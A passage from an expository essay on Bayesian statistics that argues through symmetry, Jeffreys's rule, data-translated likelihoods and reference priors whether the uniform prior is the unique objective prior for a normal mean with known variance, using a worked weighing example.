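# The uniform prior as the unique objective prior for a normal mean with known variance

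## What does the claim say, and what is meant by an objective prior?

Bayesian statistics uses probability to describe uncertainty about unknown quantities, not only about the outcomes of chance events. A Bayesian analysis therefore starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the data come in. Bayes's theorem combines the prior with the data to give a second distribution, the posterior. Critics have long asked where the prior comes from. Subjectivists answer that it records the analyst's beliefs. Other statisticians look for formal rules that produce a prior from the mathematical description of the experiment alone, and they call such a prior objective.

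Several such rules exist, and in many problems they give different priors. Estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance seems to be an exception. Rules with quite different motivations all give the uniform prior here, which has the same density at every point of the real line, and many statisticians regard it as the one objective prior for the problem. The strength of that claim depends on what "one" and "objective" mean, and both words are easier to define with the calculations at hand.

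### The model, and the posterior from the uniform prior

Suppose a laboratory compares an object with a standard weight. Let θ be the true difference in milligrams, positive if the object is heavier, and suppose each weighing returns θ plus a random error. In the normal location model, the errors are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and known variance σ². The standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance, measures how widely single readings scatter. Changing θ shifts the distribution of the readings without altering its shape, so statisticians call θ a location parameter.

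A single reading x has the density

p(x | θ) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(x − θ)² / (2σ²)).

For n independent readings the densities multiply. Once the experiment is over the laboratory knows the readings and does not know θ, so it makes sense to treat the product as a function of θ. This function is the likelihood. It simplifies a good deal, because

Σ(xᵢ − θ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − θ)²,

where x̄ is the sample mean, and the first sum on the right does not involve θ. What remains is

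L(θ) ∝ exp(−(θ − x̄)² / (2s²)), with s = σ/√n.

The sign ∝ means "equal apart from a factor that does not depend on θ". The quantity s is the standard error, the standard deviation of the sample mean. Two sets of n readings with the same mean lead to the same conclusions about θ, even if the individual readings differ.

Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior density π(θ) by the likelihood and rescales the result so that its total area is 1:

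π(θ | x) = π(θ)L(θ) / ∫π(t)L(t)dt.

If π(θ) = c for every θ, where c is any positive constant, then c cancels from the numerator and denominator of the posterior. The integral of exp(−(t − x̄)²/(2s²)) over t is s√(2π), so the posterior is the normal distribution with mean x̄ and variance s², written N(x̄, s²).

A constant density over the whole real line has infinite area whatever the value of c, so the uniform prior is not a probability distribution. Statisticians call a prior density with infinite total weight an improper prior, and they have long disputed whether it is legitimate to use one. The arithmetic of Bayes's formula works as long as the denominator is finite, and here the denominator is c·s√(2π). Some improper priors make the denominator infinite. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025), an introduction for students, gives the example of a single trial that either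 succeeds or fails. If the prior is uniform on the logarithm of the odds of success, the denominator is infinite whichever way the trial comes out, and there is no posterior distribution.

As a running example, let σ = 10 and n = 25, so that s = 10/5 = 2, and let the 25 readings average x̄ = 3. The uniform prior gives the posterior N(3, 4). A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.95, so the 95% credible interval, which contains θ with posterior probability 0.95, is 3 ± 1.96 × 2, or (−0.92, 6.92). Zero is 1.5 standard deviations below the posterior mean, so the posterior probability that θ is positive is 0.933.

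### What a normal prior does instead

Somebody who knows something about such objects might start from a normal prior N(m, τ²), with m the best guess and τ a measure of how far off it could be. The exponents of prior and likelihood add, giving

−(θ − x̄)²/(2s²) − (θ − m)²/(2τ²),

which is again a quadratic in θ. The coefficient of θ² is −½(1/s² + 1/τ²) and that of θ is x̄/s² + m/τ². Completing the square, the posterior is normal with

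variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/τ²) and mean = (x̄/s² + m/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²).

The posterior mean is a weighted average of x̄, with weight 1/s², and the prior mean, with weight 1/τ², where s² is the sampling variance of x̄ and τ² is the prior variance. As τ grows, 1/τ² goes to zero, so the posterior mean goes to x̄ and the posterior variance goes to s². The posterior from the normal prior therefore tends to the posterior from the uniform prior.

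With m = 0 and τ = 2, the prior is N(0, 4). Its variance equals s², so the posterior mean falls halfway between 0 and 3. The posterior is N(1.5, 2), and the probability that θ is positive drops from 0.933 to 0.856. N(0, 4) is not a vague prior here, because it has exactly the same effect as 25 further weighings that average zero. According to *Reading Theorie Analytique des Probabilites* (2012), Laplace also treated a non-uniform prior as an additional set of data, so that he could always use the uniform one. With a wider normal prior, the posterior moves back toward the original N(3, 4).

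| Prior | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 95% credible interval | Probability that θ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 4), τ = 2 | 1.50 | 1.41 | (−1.27, 4.27) | 0.856 |
| N(0, 100), τ = 10 | 2.88 | 1.96 | (−0.96, 6.73) | 0.929 |
| N(0, 10000), τ = 100 | 3.00 | 2.00 | (−0.92, 6.92) | 0.933 |
| Uniform | 3.00 | 2.00 | (−0.92, 6.92) | 0.933 |

A large τ does not guarantee that the posterior mean is close to x̄, though, because the convergence holds for fixed m and fixed data. The posterior mean differs from x̄ by a fraction s²/(s² + τ²) of the distance between x̄ and m. With τ = 100 and a wild guess of m = 1000, the posterior mean is about 3.4 instead of 3.

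Normal priors approach the uniform prior only after rescaling, because the density of N(0, τ²) tends to zero everywhere as τ grows. Multiplying that density by τ√(2π) gives exp(−θ²/(2τ²)), which tends to 1 at every θ. The multiplier cancels in Bayes's formula, so it does not affect any posterior. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, define two priors as the same if one is a positive constant times the other, and in that sense the normal priors converge to the uniform one.

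### From Laplace to Jeffreys

The uniform prior is as old as the systematic use of Bayes's theorem. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes Laplace's memoir as the first widely read account of reasoning from data back to their causes. The memoir dealt with location parameters as well as proportions, and Laplace took the possible causes of an event as equally probable beforehand. He asked how an astronomer should combine three conflicting observations of the same instant, given a symmetric curve for the probability of an error. He showed that the point the true instant is as likely to precede as to follow is also the point that minimizes the expected size of the error. Both calculations need a prior for the true instant, and Gill (2021), in *Laplace's "Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens"*, remarks that Laplace assumed a uniform one "more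 tacitly than explicitly".

In his 1809 book on the orbits of heavenly bodies, Carl Friedrich Gauss explicitly assumed that all values of the unknown quantities were "equally probable previous to the observations". D'Agostini (2020) sets out the passage in *The Gauss' Bayes Factor*. Gauss first proved that if two hypotheses are equally probable before an event, the ratio of their probabilities after it equals the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the event. He then applied this to continuous quantities, making the posterior proportional to the likelihood and integrating from −∞ to +∞. This is the uniform prior on the whole line, which has infinite total weight. D'Agostini thinks the assumption is very reasonable for measurements of this sort, where prior knowledge is slight compared with what the observations supply.

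Gauss assumed a uniform prior and derived the normal law of error from it. He supposed that errors have an unknown density φ and required the posterior always to peak at the arithmetic mean x̄. Let g be the slope of log φ. With a uniform prior, the peak is at x̄ only if the values of g at the deviations xᵢ − x̄ sum to zero. Let one reading lie (n − 1)d above the mean and the remaining n − 1 lie d below it. Then g((n − 1)d) = −(n − 1)g(−d). Taking n = 2 gives g(d) = −g(−d), so g((n − 1)d) = (n − 1)g(d) for every n and d, and a continuous g with this property is a straight line through the origin. Hence φ is proportional to exp(−ku²/2) for some k, which is the normal law. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) calls this an awkward justification, and it does assume from the start that the arithmetic mean is the right answer. Laplace gave a better reason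 for the normal law in 1810, when he proved that the average of many independent quantities is approximately normal whatever the distribution of each. The modern claim reverses Gauss's argument, starting from the normal model and deriving the uniform prior.

Putting a constant prior on every unknown was called inverse probability, and it was arguably the dominant form of statistical inference until the 1920s, according to *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* by Berger, Bernardo and Sun. The most serious objection to it was that whether a prior is uniform depends on the choice of parameter. The weighing could be described by e^θ instead of θ, which is artificial for milligrams but natural when θ is itself a logarithm. Kass and Wasserman use this example in their 1996 review, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*: if θ has a uniform prior then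 e^θ does not, and vice versa.

The difference can be large. By the change-of-variables rule, a uniform prior on e^θ is a prior on θ with density proportional to e^θ. This shifts the posterior up by s², from N(3, 4) to N(7, 4) in the example, and raises the probability that θ is positive from 0.933 to 0.9998 on the same 25 readings. The shift equals s standard errors, so it would matter much less with more precise data, and at s = 0.1 it would be only a tenth of a standard error. Berger and colleagues give a case where the choice of prior hardly matters. For 5 successes in 30 trials, a uniform prior on the success probability gives an estimate of 0.188 and a uniform prior on the arcsine of its square root gives 0.177, with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.07.

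Laplace was aware of this difficulty. Berger and colleagues report that he argued one should first choose a description of the problem in which the different values are equally likely. But this doesn't resolve the difficulty, because one then needs a reason to prefer that description.

In the 1930s Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, proposed different priors for different kinds of parameter. He used a constant density for a parameter that ranges over a bounded interval or the whole real line, and 1/σ for a positive quantity such as a standard deviation, chiefly because the form stays the same for σ² or any other power. He did not think that infinite weight raised any fundamental difficulty. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, quote his remark that for ignorance over an infinite range it may be convenient to represent certainty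 by ∞ rather than 1, but they find this convention mathematically unsatisfactory. In 1946 he published a general rule that makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information (a measure of how sharply the data distinguish θ from nearby values) and leads to the same conclusions under every reparametrisation. This rule also gives the uniform prior for a normal mean when σ is known.

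### What "objective" can mean

Jeffreys's work began the objective school of Bayesian statistics, but its members have used "objective" in different senses, and Jeffreys himself changed his mind about what it meant.

Jeffreys wrote in the first edition of *Scientific Inference* (1931) that on given data a proposition has "one and only one probability", and that anyone who assigns another "is simply wrong". Savage, a leading subjectivist, later called the view that a body of evidence justifies exactly one opinion the necessarist view. On this view, if the uniform prior is the objective one, it is the correct expression of knowing nothing about θ, and someone who starts from N(0, 4) without evidence for it has made a mistake.

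Kass and Wasserman trace the passage's later history. The first edition of *Theory of Probability* (1939) contained a similar passage, and Jeffreys altered that section in the editions of 1948 and 1961. In the later versions he wrote that "in a different world" the choice would be a matter for the International Research Council. In a 1955 paper he allowed that there might be "many equally good methods", in which case scientists could choose among them by international agreement, as they had chosen their units of measurement. The second edition of *Scientific Inference* (1957) omits the sentences about one and only one probability. Savage complained that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" exactly, and Jeffreys replied in 1963, "but who needs a definition?"

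This is good evidence that Jeffreys stopped believing that logic dictates a single prior, and Kass and Wasserman therefore reject the philosopher Ian Hacking's statement that for Jeffreys there was only one right distribution. It is much weaker evidence that he gave up looking for one. He still believed in an initial stage of inquiry at which the investigator has no opinion, and held that hypotheses deserve equal probabilities at that stage unless there is a definite reason to favour one. In 1961 he still expected his principles to "indicate a unique choice" in some cases, and a normal mean with known variance is a natural candidate.

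This change affects how one should argue about the uniform prior, because a convention is not true or false. If the uniform prior is objective in the way the metre is, as an agreed standard, then someone who uses N(0, 4) has departed from that standard and ought to say so, but has not reasoned badly. The standard's uniqueness would not be a great discovery either, since people adopt a standard in order to have only one. One could still fairly ask why they should adopt the uniform prior.

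Two further meanings of "objective" supply possible reasons. A prior may be objective because it contains as little information as possible, so that the conclusions come from the model and the data. Once information is defined, which prior contains the least is a mathematical question. Or a prior may be objective because of how its posteriors perform in the long run. Suppose the experiment is repeated many times with θ fixed, and a 95% credible interval is computed each time. The proportion of intervals that contain θ is the coverage, and a prior does well if the coverage is close to 95% whatever θ is. This test does not depend on anyone's beliefs, and it appeals to frequentists, who define probability as long-run frequency and do not use priors.

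Berger and colleagues combine these ideas and leave out the necessarist one. They write that "there is no unambiguous objectivity" and think attempts to define it formally are mostly misguided. They recommend finding priors that have minimal information in some sense and perform well in the long run, and then agreeing as a profession to use them. For a normal mean with known variance, they give π(θ) = 1 as the standard objective prior.

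Students today meet objective priors described both as formal tools and in the older language of ignorance. Sosa and colleagues contrast subjective priors, which come from expert knowledge, with objective ones, which they treat as a formal device for applying Bayes's theorem. They list invariance, minimal informativeness and correct coverage as the usual criteria. A few pages later, they derive the uniform prior for the normal mean in two ways. The first uses Laplace's principle that indistinguishable possibilities deserve equal probability. The second uses Jeffreys's rule, with the comment that the constant density reflects "uniform ignorance" about the location. They also show that Laplace's principle doesn't determine which parametrisation should have the uniform prior, so the first derivation has little force of its own and the argument depends mainly on the criteria.

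### The claim in exact form

For a normal mean θ with known variance, the claim is that a prior meets a given criterion of objectivity if and only if its density is π(θ) = c for some constant c > 0. "Unique" therefore means unique up to a constant multiple, which is enough because c cancels from every posterior.

Gauss's requirement gives a simple example of a uniqueness theorem. Suppose that the prior density π is positive and smooth, and require the posterior to peak at x̄ for every value of x̄. The logarithm of the posterior is log π(θ) − (θ − x̄)²/(2s²), plus a constant. Its slope must be zero at θ = x̄, and the second term has slope zero there, so log π must too. Since x̄ can be any real number, log π has slope zero everywhere and π is constant. This proves uniqueness, but it is a poor argument for objectivity because it assumes that x̄ is the right estimate, and because the peak can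 move to a different value of θ when the posterior is written as a density for e^θ. The value of a uniqueness theorem depends on its criterion, and the serious candidates are symmetry, minimal information and long-run performance.

The result also depends on the model. If σ is unknown as well as θ, Jeffreys's rules conflict. Treating the two parameters separately gives a joint prior proportional to 1/σ, while applying the general rule to both at once gives 1/σ². He preferred the first. The plan for collecting the data can also matter. Sosa and colleagues compare an experimenter who decides on 12 trials and sees 3 successes with one who continues until the third success and needs 12 trials. The two likelihoods are proportional, yet Jeffreys's rule gives the two experimenters different priors for the same success probability. The same problem can arise with a normal mean. If the laboratory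 stops after one weighing when the reading is positive and otherwise goes on to 25, the expected number of weighings depends on θ, so the Fisher information is not constant and Jeffreys's rule no longer gives the uniform prior. The claim therefore assumes that the number of readings is fixed in advance.

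## Does the symmetry of the problem single out the uniform prior?

Suppose two analysts weigh the same object against different standard weights, A and B, where B is b milligrams lighter than A. If the object is θ milligrams heavier than A, it is φ = θ + b milligrams heavier than B. A reading x against A corresponds to a reading y = x + b against B, and y has a normal distribution with mean φ and the same variance σ². Both analysts are therefore using the same normal location model, written with different symbols. A formal rule that derives the prior from the model alone has to give both of them the same function π.

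Their priors also concern the same object, so they should agree about it. The weight that the first analyst gives to θ between 1 and 2 should equal the weight that the second gives to φ between 1 + b and 2 + b. In terms of densities, the second analyst's density at φ should equal the first analyst's density at φ − b. Since both densities are π,

π(φ) = π(φ − b) for every φ and every b.

Taking b = φ gives π(φ) = π(0), so π is constant.

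Kass and Wasserman give the argument in roughly this form, with two statisticians whose recorded values differ by a constant. Jaynes (1968) developed the general method in *Prior Probabilities*, using the mathematics of symmetry from theoretical physics. He starts from the principle that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. He defines complete ignorance of a location as a state of knowledge that stays the same when the location shifts. If a shift made the problem look different, the person must already have known something about the location. The method is to list the transformations that turn the problem into an equivalent one, then solve for the prior that they leave unchanged.

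Jaynes distinguished this from Laplace's principle, which relies on an often unreliable intuition about which events are equally likely. It is easier to check whether two whole problems are equivalent, because one can write down both models and compare them.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the prior having a density. Suppose only that the prior gives every bounded interval a finite weight, and gives an interval and all its shifted copies the same weight. Let w be the weight of an interval of length 1. Cut it into m equal pieces. The pieces are shifted copies of one another, so each has weight w/m, and an interval made of k such pieces has weight kw/m. An interval of any other length ℓ lies between two of these, and making m larger squeezes its weight to wℓ. The weight of every interval is therefore proportional to its length, which is the uniform prior. (If w were zero, the whole line would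 have no weight at all.)

Shifts form a group because one shift followed by another is again a shift, and every shift has an inverse. A Haar measure gives a set the same weight after every transformation in a group. For the group of shifts, the Haar measure is length, and it is unique up to a constant factor. When σ is unknown too, the group is larger and has two Haar measures, left and right, which give different priors.

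The proof also shows why the uniform prior has infinite total weight. The line contains infinitely many non-overlapping copies of any bounded interval, and they all have the same positive weight. No proper prior can have this symmetry, so anyone who accepts it has to accept an improper prior.

### Symmetry up to a constant factor

The two analysts asked for slightly more than they needed. Since a constant factor cancels from every posterior, it would be enough for their densities to be proportional. The requirement then becomes

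π(φ − b) = k(b)π(φ),

where the factor k may depend on the shift b but not on φ. Kass and Wasserman call this weaker condition relative invariance and note that it admits many more priors.

To find them, let g(θ) = π(θ)/π(0). Setting φ = 0 in the requirement gives k(b) = g(−b), and therefore g(φ − b) = g(φ)g(−b). A positive continuous function that turns sums into products like this has to be an exponential. The priors that pass the weaker test are

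π(θ) ∝ exp(aθ),

one for each real number a, and the uniform prior is the case a = 0.

Multiplying by the likelihood gives the exponent aθ − (θ − x̄)²/(2s²), and completing the square shows that the posterior is N(x̄ + as², s²). In the running example, s = 2 and x̄ = 3. Setting a = 0.1 therefore moves the posterior up by 0.4, from N(3, 4) to N(3.4, 4), and raises the probability that θ is positive from 0.933 to 0.955. The second analyst, whose readings average 3 + b, gets N(3.4 + b, 4), so the two analysts agree about the object.

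With a = 0.1, the prior density rises by about 10.5% with each extra milligram. This amounts to an opinion that heavier objects are more likely, but the rate of increase is the same everywhere, so changing the origin only multiplies the density by a constant. The prior that is uniform on e^θ, which moved the same posterior up by 4 milligrams, is the member of the family with a = 1. Invariance under shifts cannot exclude it if proportional priors count as equal.

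The normal model has a second symmetry, reflection, which excludes the priors exp(aθ) with a ≠ 0 that shifts allow. When θ is the difference between two weights, its sign depends on which one the analyst calls the object and which the standard. Exchanging them turns every reading x into −x, which is normal with mean −θ and variance σ². The reversed problem is again the normal location model, so the prior has to satisfy π(−θ) = kπ(θ) for some constant k. Setting θ = 0 shows that k = 1, and exp(−aθ) equals exp(aθ) for every θ only if a = 0. Shifts and reflection together therefore leave only the uniform prior. Reflection alone is not enough, because every prior symmetric about zero, such as N(0, 4), satisfies its condition.

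A change of units also gives a = 0, but only if the prior may not depend on the precision of the balance. In micrograms the parameter is θ′ = 1000θ, and exp(aθ) becomes exp(aθ′/1000). If the prior must have the same form in both units, then a = a/1000, so a = 0. But the standard deviation also changes, from 10 to 10,000, so the two models are not identical, and a rule could use σ to choose the prior. For example, exp(θ/σ) is the same prior in every unit because θ/σ is a pure number, and with σ = 10 it is the prior with a = 0.1. Reflection excludes this prior even if the rule may use σ.

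The reflection argument relies on the symmetry of the normal curve. If the balance had skewed errors, with large positive errors more likely than large negative ones, shifting the readings would still give an equivalent problem, but reversing their signs would not. The argument therefore works for a normal mean but not for location parameters in general.

### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys's general rule is meant to be invariant under reparametrisation, not under shifts. Robert and colleagues explain that he reached it through measures of distance between probability distributions. One of these is the average log ratio of two densities under the first distribution minus its average under the second. For two nearby parameter values θ and θ′, this measure is approximately (θ − θ′)²I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. For a normal mean it is exactly (θ − θ′)²/s², so its square root is the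 number of standard errors between θ and θ′. The measure depends only on the two distributions, so reparametrisation does not change it. Jeffreys's rule weights each short interval of parameter values in proportion to its length as measured by this square root, which is √I(θ) times its ordinary length.

The Fisher information is the average, over data generated with the given θ, of minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood:

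I(θ) = E[−d²/dθ² log p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ)].

For the normal model the log-likelihood is −n(θ − x̄)²/(2σ²) plus terms without θ. Its second derivative is −n/σ² whatever the data, so

I(θ) = n/σ² and √I(θ) = 1/s.

Because √I(θ) does not depend on θ, Jeffreys's rule gives the uniform prior. In the example √I(θ) = 0.5, so 2 milligrams is one unit of distance anywhere on the line. Berger and colleagues show that the rule gives the uniform prior for every location model to which it applies, including skewed ones, because shifting the variable of integration removes θ from the formula for I(θ). The rule therefore excludes exp(aθ) with a ≠ 0 without using reflection symmetry.

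Now let φ = h(θ) be another parameter, with h smooth and one-to-one. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to φ is its slope with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. The Fisher information is also the average squared slope, so I(φ) = I(θ)(dθ/dφ)², and

√I(φ) = √I(θ) · |dθ/dφ|.

Jeffreys's prior transforms by the change-of-variables rule for densities, so applying Jeffreys's rule to φ gives the same prior as applying it to θ and then converting to φ.

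Take φ = θ³. Then θ = φ^(1/3) and |dθ/dφ| = |φ|^(−2/3)/3, so the rule gives a prior density for φ proportional to |φ|^(−2/3). This is far from uniform, and it goes to infinity at φ = 0. The posterior density is proportional to

|φ|^(−2/3) · exp(−(φ^(1/3) − x̄)²/(2s²)).

To find the probability that φ is positive, we substitute φ = u³, which gives dφ = 3u²du. The factor u² cancels the prior's u^(−2), so the probability is the integral of exp(−(u − 3)²/8) over positive u, divided by its integral over the whole line. This is 0.933, as before. The 95% credible interval for φ is (−0.78, 331), whose ends are the cubes of −0.92 and 6.92, the ends of the interval for θ.

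By contrast, a uniform prior on φ is equivalent to a prior on θ proportional to θ². With the same 25 readings, it gives a posterior mean of 4.85 for θ and a probability of 0.993 that θ is positive.

Jeffreys's rule and Jaynes's argument do not always agree. Jaynes describes two observers who count random events to estimate their rate λ, using watches that run at different speeds. Requiring both to use the same prior density gives 1/λ. For a Poisson count, the standard model of such events, Berger and colleagues calculate that Jeffreys's rule gives 1/√λ. If θ = log λ, changing watches shifts θ, the first prior is uniform in θ, and the second is exp(θ/2). Two respectable arguments therefore choose different members of the family of exponential priors. Unlike a normal mean, event counts have no mirror symmetry that could decide between them.

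### Other invariant rules

Kass and Wasserman point out that other priors besides Jeffreys's are invariant under reparametrisation, and refer to Hartigan's work on priors for ignorance in *Invariant Prior Distributions* (1964). Hartigan reports that invariance rarely determines a prior exactly, and he calls his further methods for choosing one "less compelling". In *Objective Priors* (2011), Ghosh looks for the prior that lies as far as possible from its posterior. When he measures the distance by the chi-square divergence, he gets a rule that is invariant under reparametrisation but differs from Jeffreys's, even in problems with one parameter.

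Other rules that are invariant under reparametrisation are easy to construct. For instance, one can multiply Jeffreys's density by exp(0.1 × the expected reading). The expected reading depends only on the distribution, not on whether it is parametrised by θ or θ³, so the new rule is also invariant. For a normal mean, it gives a prior proportional to exp(0.1θ).

This rule depends on how the analyst records the data, because replacing x with −x changes the sign of the expected reading. *On obtaining invariant prior distributions* (1993) treats Jeffreys's rule as a special case of a more general procedure and notes that Jeffreys's prior, by contrast, is invariant to both the description of the data and the choice of parameter.

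For a normal mean, the uniform prior is the only one that satisfies both kinds of invariance together. Suppose a rule assigns each model a prior with a positive, continuous density, and the result doesn't depend on how the parameter is labelled or how the readings are recorded. If we add b to every reading and rename θ as θ + b, we get the same normal location model, so the rule must return the same prior. By the two invariances, it must also return the original prior shifted by b. The prior is therefore proportional to each of its shifted copies, so it has the form exp(aθ) up to a constant. Applying the same argument with the signs of the readings and θ reversed gives a = 0. Jeffreys's rule is one of many rules with both invariances, and they all give the uniform prior for this model.

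### A likelihood that only moves

George Box and George Tiao offered a more visual argument in their 1973 textbook on Bayesian inference. As Kass and Wasserman describe it, a likelihood is "data-translated" if it has the form f(θ − t), where t is a number computed from the data and f does not depend on the data. For a normal mean, t is x̄ and f(u) = exp(−u²/(2s²)). If the 25 readings averaged 7 instead of 3, the likelihood would be the same bell curve shifted 4 milligrams to the right, because the data determine only the curve's position and its shape is fixed before the experiment.

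Under a uniform prior, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood, so posteriors from different samples of the same size differ only in location. Box and Tiao regarded the uniform prior as noninformative in this sense.

The idea does distinguish θ from functions of θ such as φ = θ³, for which the likelihood changes shape with the data. If the standard error is 2, the values of θ within one standard error of x̄ = 3 run from 1 to 5, a range of 124 in φ. For x̄ = 7 they run from 5 to 9, a range of 604 in φ. This gives a reason to choose a prior that is uniform in θ rather than in θ³.

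Requiring posteriors for different data to differ only in location is a weak test of priors, though. The prior N(0, 4) gives the posterior N(1.5, 2) when x̄ = 3 and N(3.5, 2) when x̄ = 7, which also differ only in location, yet nobody would call that prior noninformative here. The uniform prior differs in that its posterior moves as far as the data do, by 4 milligrams instead of 2. But the priors exp(aθ) also meet this stricter condition, because their posteriors are centered at a fixed distance as² from x̄. The argument from data-translated likelihoods, like the argument from shifts, therefore needs reflection symmetry as well to single out the uniform prior.

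It also applies exactly to very few models. Kass and Wasserman cite a result by Kass that only the normal and gamma families have data-translated likelihoods when the parameter can be any real number and the set of possible data does not depend on it. For other models, Box and Tiao used an approximation. They chose a parameter with constant Fisher information, so that the likelihood in large samples is close to a normal curve of fixed width, and gave it a uniform prior. This gives the same prior as Jeffreys's rule.

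### The model's symmetry and a person's knowledge

All these arguments start from the symmetry of the model. Jaynes wanted to conclude something about a state of mind, which takes a further step. The errors of a balance may have the same distribution whatever the true weight, but the person using it need not find every true weight equally plausible.

Jaynes's argument applies only to someone who is completely ignorant of the mean, which by his definition requires that shifting the problem by any amount would make it look no different to them. People who measure things are almost never that ignorant. Someone who compares an object with a standard weight has picked a standard that roughly matches, so they would find a difference of a milligram unremarkable and a difference of a tonne impossible. Shifting the problem by a tonne would make it look very different to them, so the argument doesn't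 apply. The same goes for temperatures, distances, blood pressures and nearly every other quantity that people measure.

Jaynes thought it absurd to reject the idea of complete ignorance on the grounds that nobody is ever in that state. He wrote that one might as well reject Euclidean geometry because physical points do not exist. The comparison is fair up to a point, since idealisations can be useful. But he also conceded that the words "complete ignorance" are too vague to determine a prior until someone specifies which transformations leave the problem equivalent. For a normal mean, the specification is that all shifts leave it equivalent, so anyone who adopts it has already assumed the shift invariance that the argument is supposed to derive.

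The idealisation does less harm than one might expect, because over a short enough stretch of the line any smooth prior is close to one of the exponential priors, with a equal to the slope of log π near x̄. The posterior mean then differs from x̄ by about as². For the prior N(0, 100) the slope at 3 is −0.03, so the shift is about −0.12, which matches the posterior mean of 2.88. A person's real prior can therefore fall to zero at a tonne without affecting the result, provided that it is nearly flat within a few standard errors of the data. But whether it is nearly flat there depends on what that person knows about the object, and cannot be deduced from the symmetry of the model.

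The best reply to the objection that nobody considers a tonne plausible is to stop claiming that the prior describes anyone's beliefs. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, written for particle physicists, emphasises that Jeffreys's prior comes from the measuring apparatus and procedure, not from thinking about the parameter. He knows of no modern statistician who believes that such priors represent ignorance, and he quotes José Bernardo, a leading advocate of objective priors and one of Berger's co-authors: "Any prior reflects some form of knowledge." On this view, the symmetry argument serves only to choose a prior for an experiment so that the conclusions do not depend on arbitrary choices of origin, sign or parameter.

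Cousins gives an example that shows a problem with this reply. Suppose one instrument measures a particle's mass m with normal errors of fixed size, and another measures m² with normal errors of fixed size. Jeffreys's rule gives a prior for m that is uniform with the first instrument and proportional to m with the second. The first prior gives equal weight to a mass between 1 and 2 and a mass between 10 and 11, while the second gives the higher range seven times the weight of the lower. The two priors cannot both describe what is known about the same particle.

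The problem gets worse when the two instruments are used together. Information from independent readings adds, so with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and one reading from each, the rule gives a density proportional to √(1/σ₁² + 4m²/σ₂²), which is neither of the earlier priors. The prior for the particle's mass has changed, even though buying a second instrument reveals nothing about the particle. Applying the rule to the first instrument and using the resulting posterior as the prior for the second also gives a different answer from applying the rule to both at once.

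This problem does not arise for a normal mean as long as every instrument measures θ itself with normal errors of known size. If the laboratory takes n₁ readings on one balance and n₂ on a more precise one, the total information is n₁/σ₁² + n₂/σ₂². This total is the same for every θ, so the prior remains uniform, and the order in which the analyst processes the readings makes no difference.

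## Is the uniform prior the one from which the data teach the most?

An experiment can add little information to a prior that concentrates on a few values of θ, and more to a vaguer one. This suggests choosing, without any appeal to symmetry, the prior to which the readings should add the most information on average. For a normal mean this again gives the uniform prior, but only if the information is counted over endless repetitions of the experiment. For the one experiment that the laboratory performs, the same criterion gives a very different prior.

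### Expected information

Information theory measures how far a set of readings moves a prior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior,

∫ π(θ | x) log[π(θ | x)/π(θ)] dθ.

The information gained from the data is zero if the posterior equals the prior and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides log 2, or about 0.69 nats, if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

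In the running example, 25 weighings with a standard error of 2 average 3 milligrams. They turn the prior N(0, 4) into the posterior N(1.5, 2), a divergence of 0.38 nats. The divergence depends on the average, which nobody knows in advance. The expected information is the mean divergence over all possible samples, weighted by their probabilities under the prior and the model together. Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, proposed it in 1956 as a measure of the information an experiment provides, and in 1979 Bernardo based a rule for choosing priors on it.

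Expected information also equals the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior. The entropy of a density p is −∫ p log p, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. For a normal distribution with variance v it is ½ log(2πe v). The prior N(m, τ²) leads to a posterior variance of 1/(1/s² + 1/τ²) whatever the readings are, so its expected information is

½ log(1 + τ²/s²).

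With s = 2, the expected information is 0.35 nats for τ = 2, 1.63 for τ = 10 and 3.91 for τ = 100. It is zero for a prior with all its weight on one value, as *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) points out, because no data can change that prior. But the formula has no upper limit as τ grows, so no prior on the whole line has the most expected information, and the question has an answer only under some restriction.

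### Endless repetitions on a bounded range

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, restrict θ to a bounded range, such as −100 to 100 milligrams. They argue that real quantities always have bounds, but that scientists usually know only that the bounds are wide. Working on the whole line would therefore be convenient if it gave nearly the same answer as any sufficiently wide range. Bernardo had made a similar point in a conversation published as *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997), where he argued that objective priors are improper only because unbounded parameter spaces are convenient.

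The construction then uses k hypothetical repetitions of the laboratory's whole set of 25 weighings. Each further set would reduce what is unknown about θ, and infinitely many would reveal θ exactly. For large k, the expected information therefore measures everything about θ that the prior leaves unknown, which Bernardo calls the missing information.

The missing information is infinite, because it takes infinitely many digits to write down the exact value of a continuous quantity. The difference between two priors can still settle down to a finite number, so the definition uses differences. Let I_k(p) be the expected information from k repetitions with prior p. A prior π maximises the missing information if, on every bounded range and for every rival p,

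lim (k → ∞) [I_k(π) − I_k(p)] ≥ 0,

where each prior is first cut down to the range and rescaled to a total weight of 1. The rivals are all the positive, continuous densities that have proper posteriors. A reference prior is one that has this property and also meets a technical condition on improper priors, which the uniform prior satisfies for a normal mean.

The repetitions are a thought experiment. Once the analyst has the prior, only the 25 actual readings enter Bayes's theorem.

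### The formula and the normal mean

The definition doesn't tell anyone how to find the prior. Berger and colleagues supply an explicit formula, which holds under mild conditions:

π(θ) = lim (k → ∞) f_k(θ)/f_k(θ₀), where f_k(θ) = exp{E[log π\*(θ | x₁, …, x_k) | θ]}.

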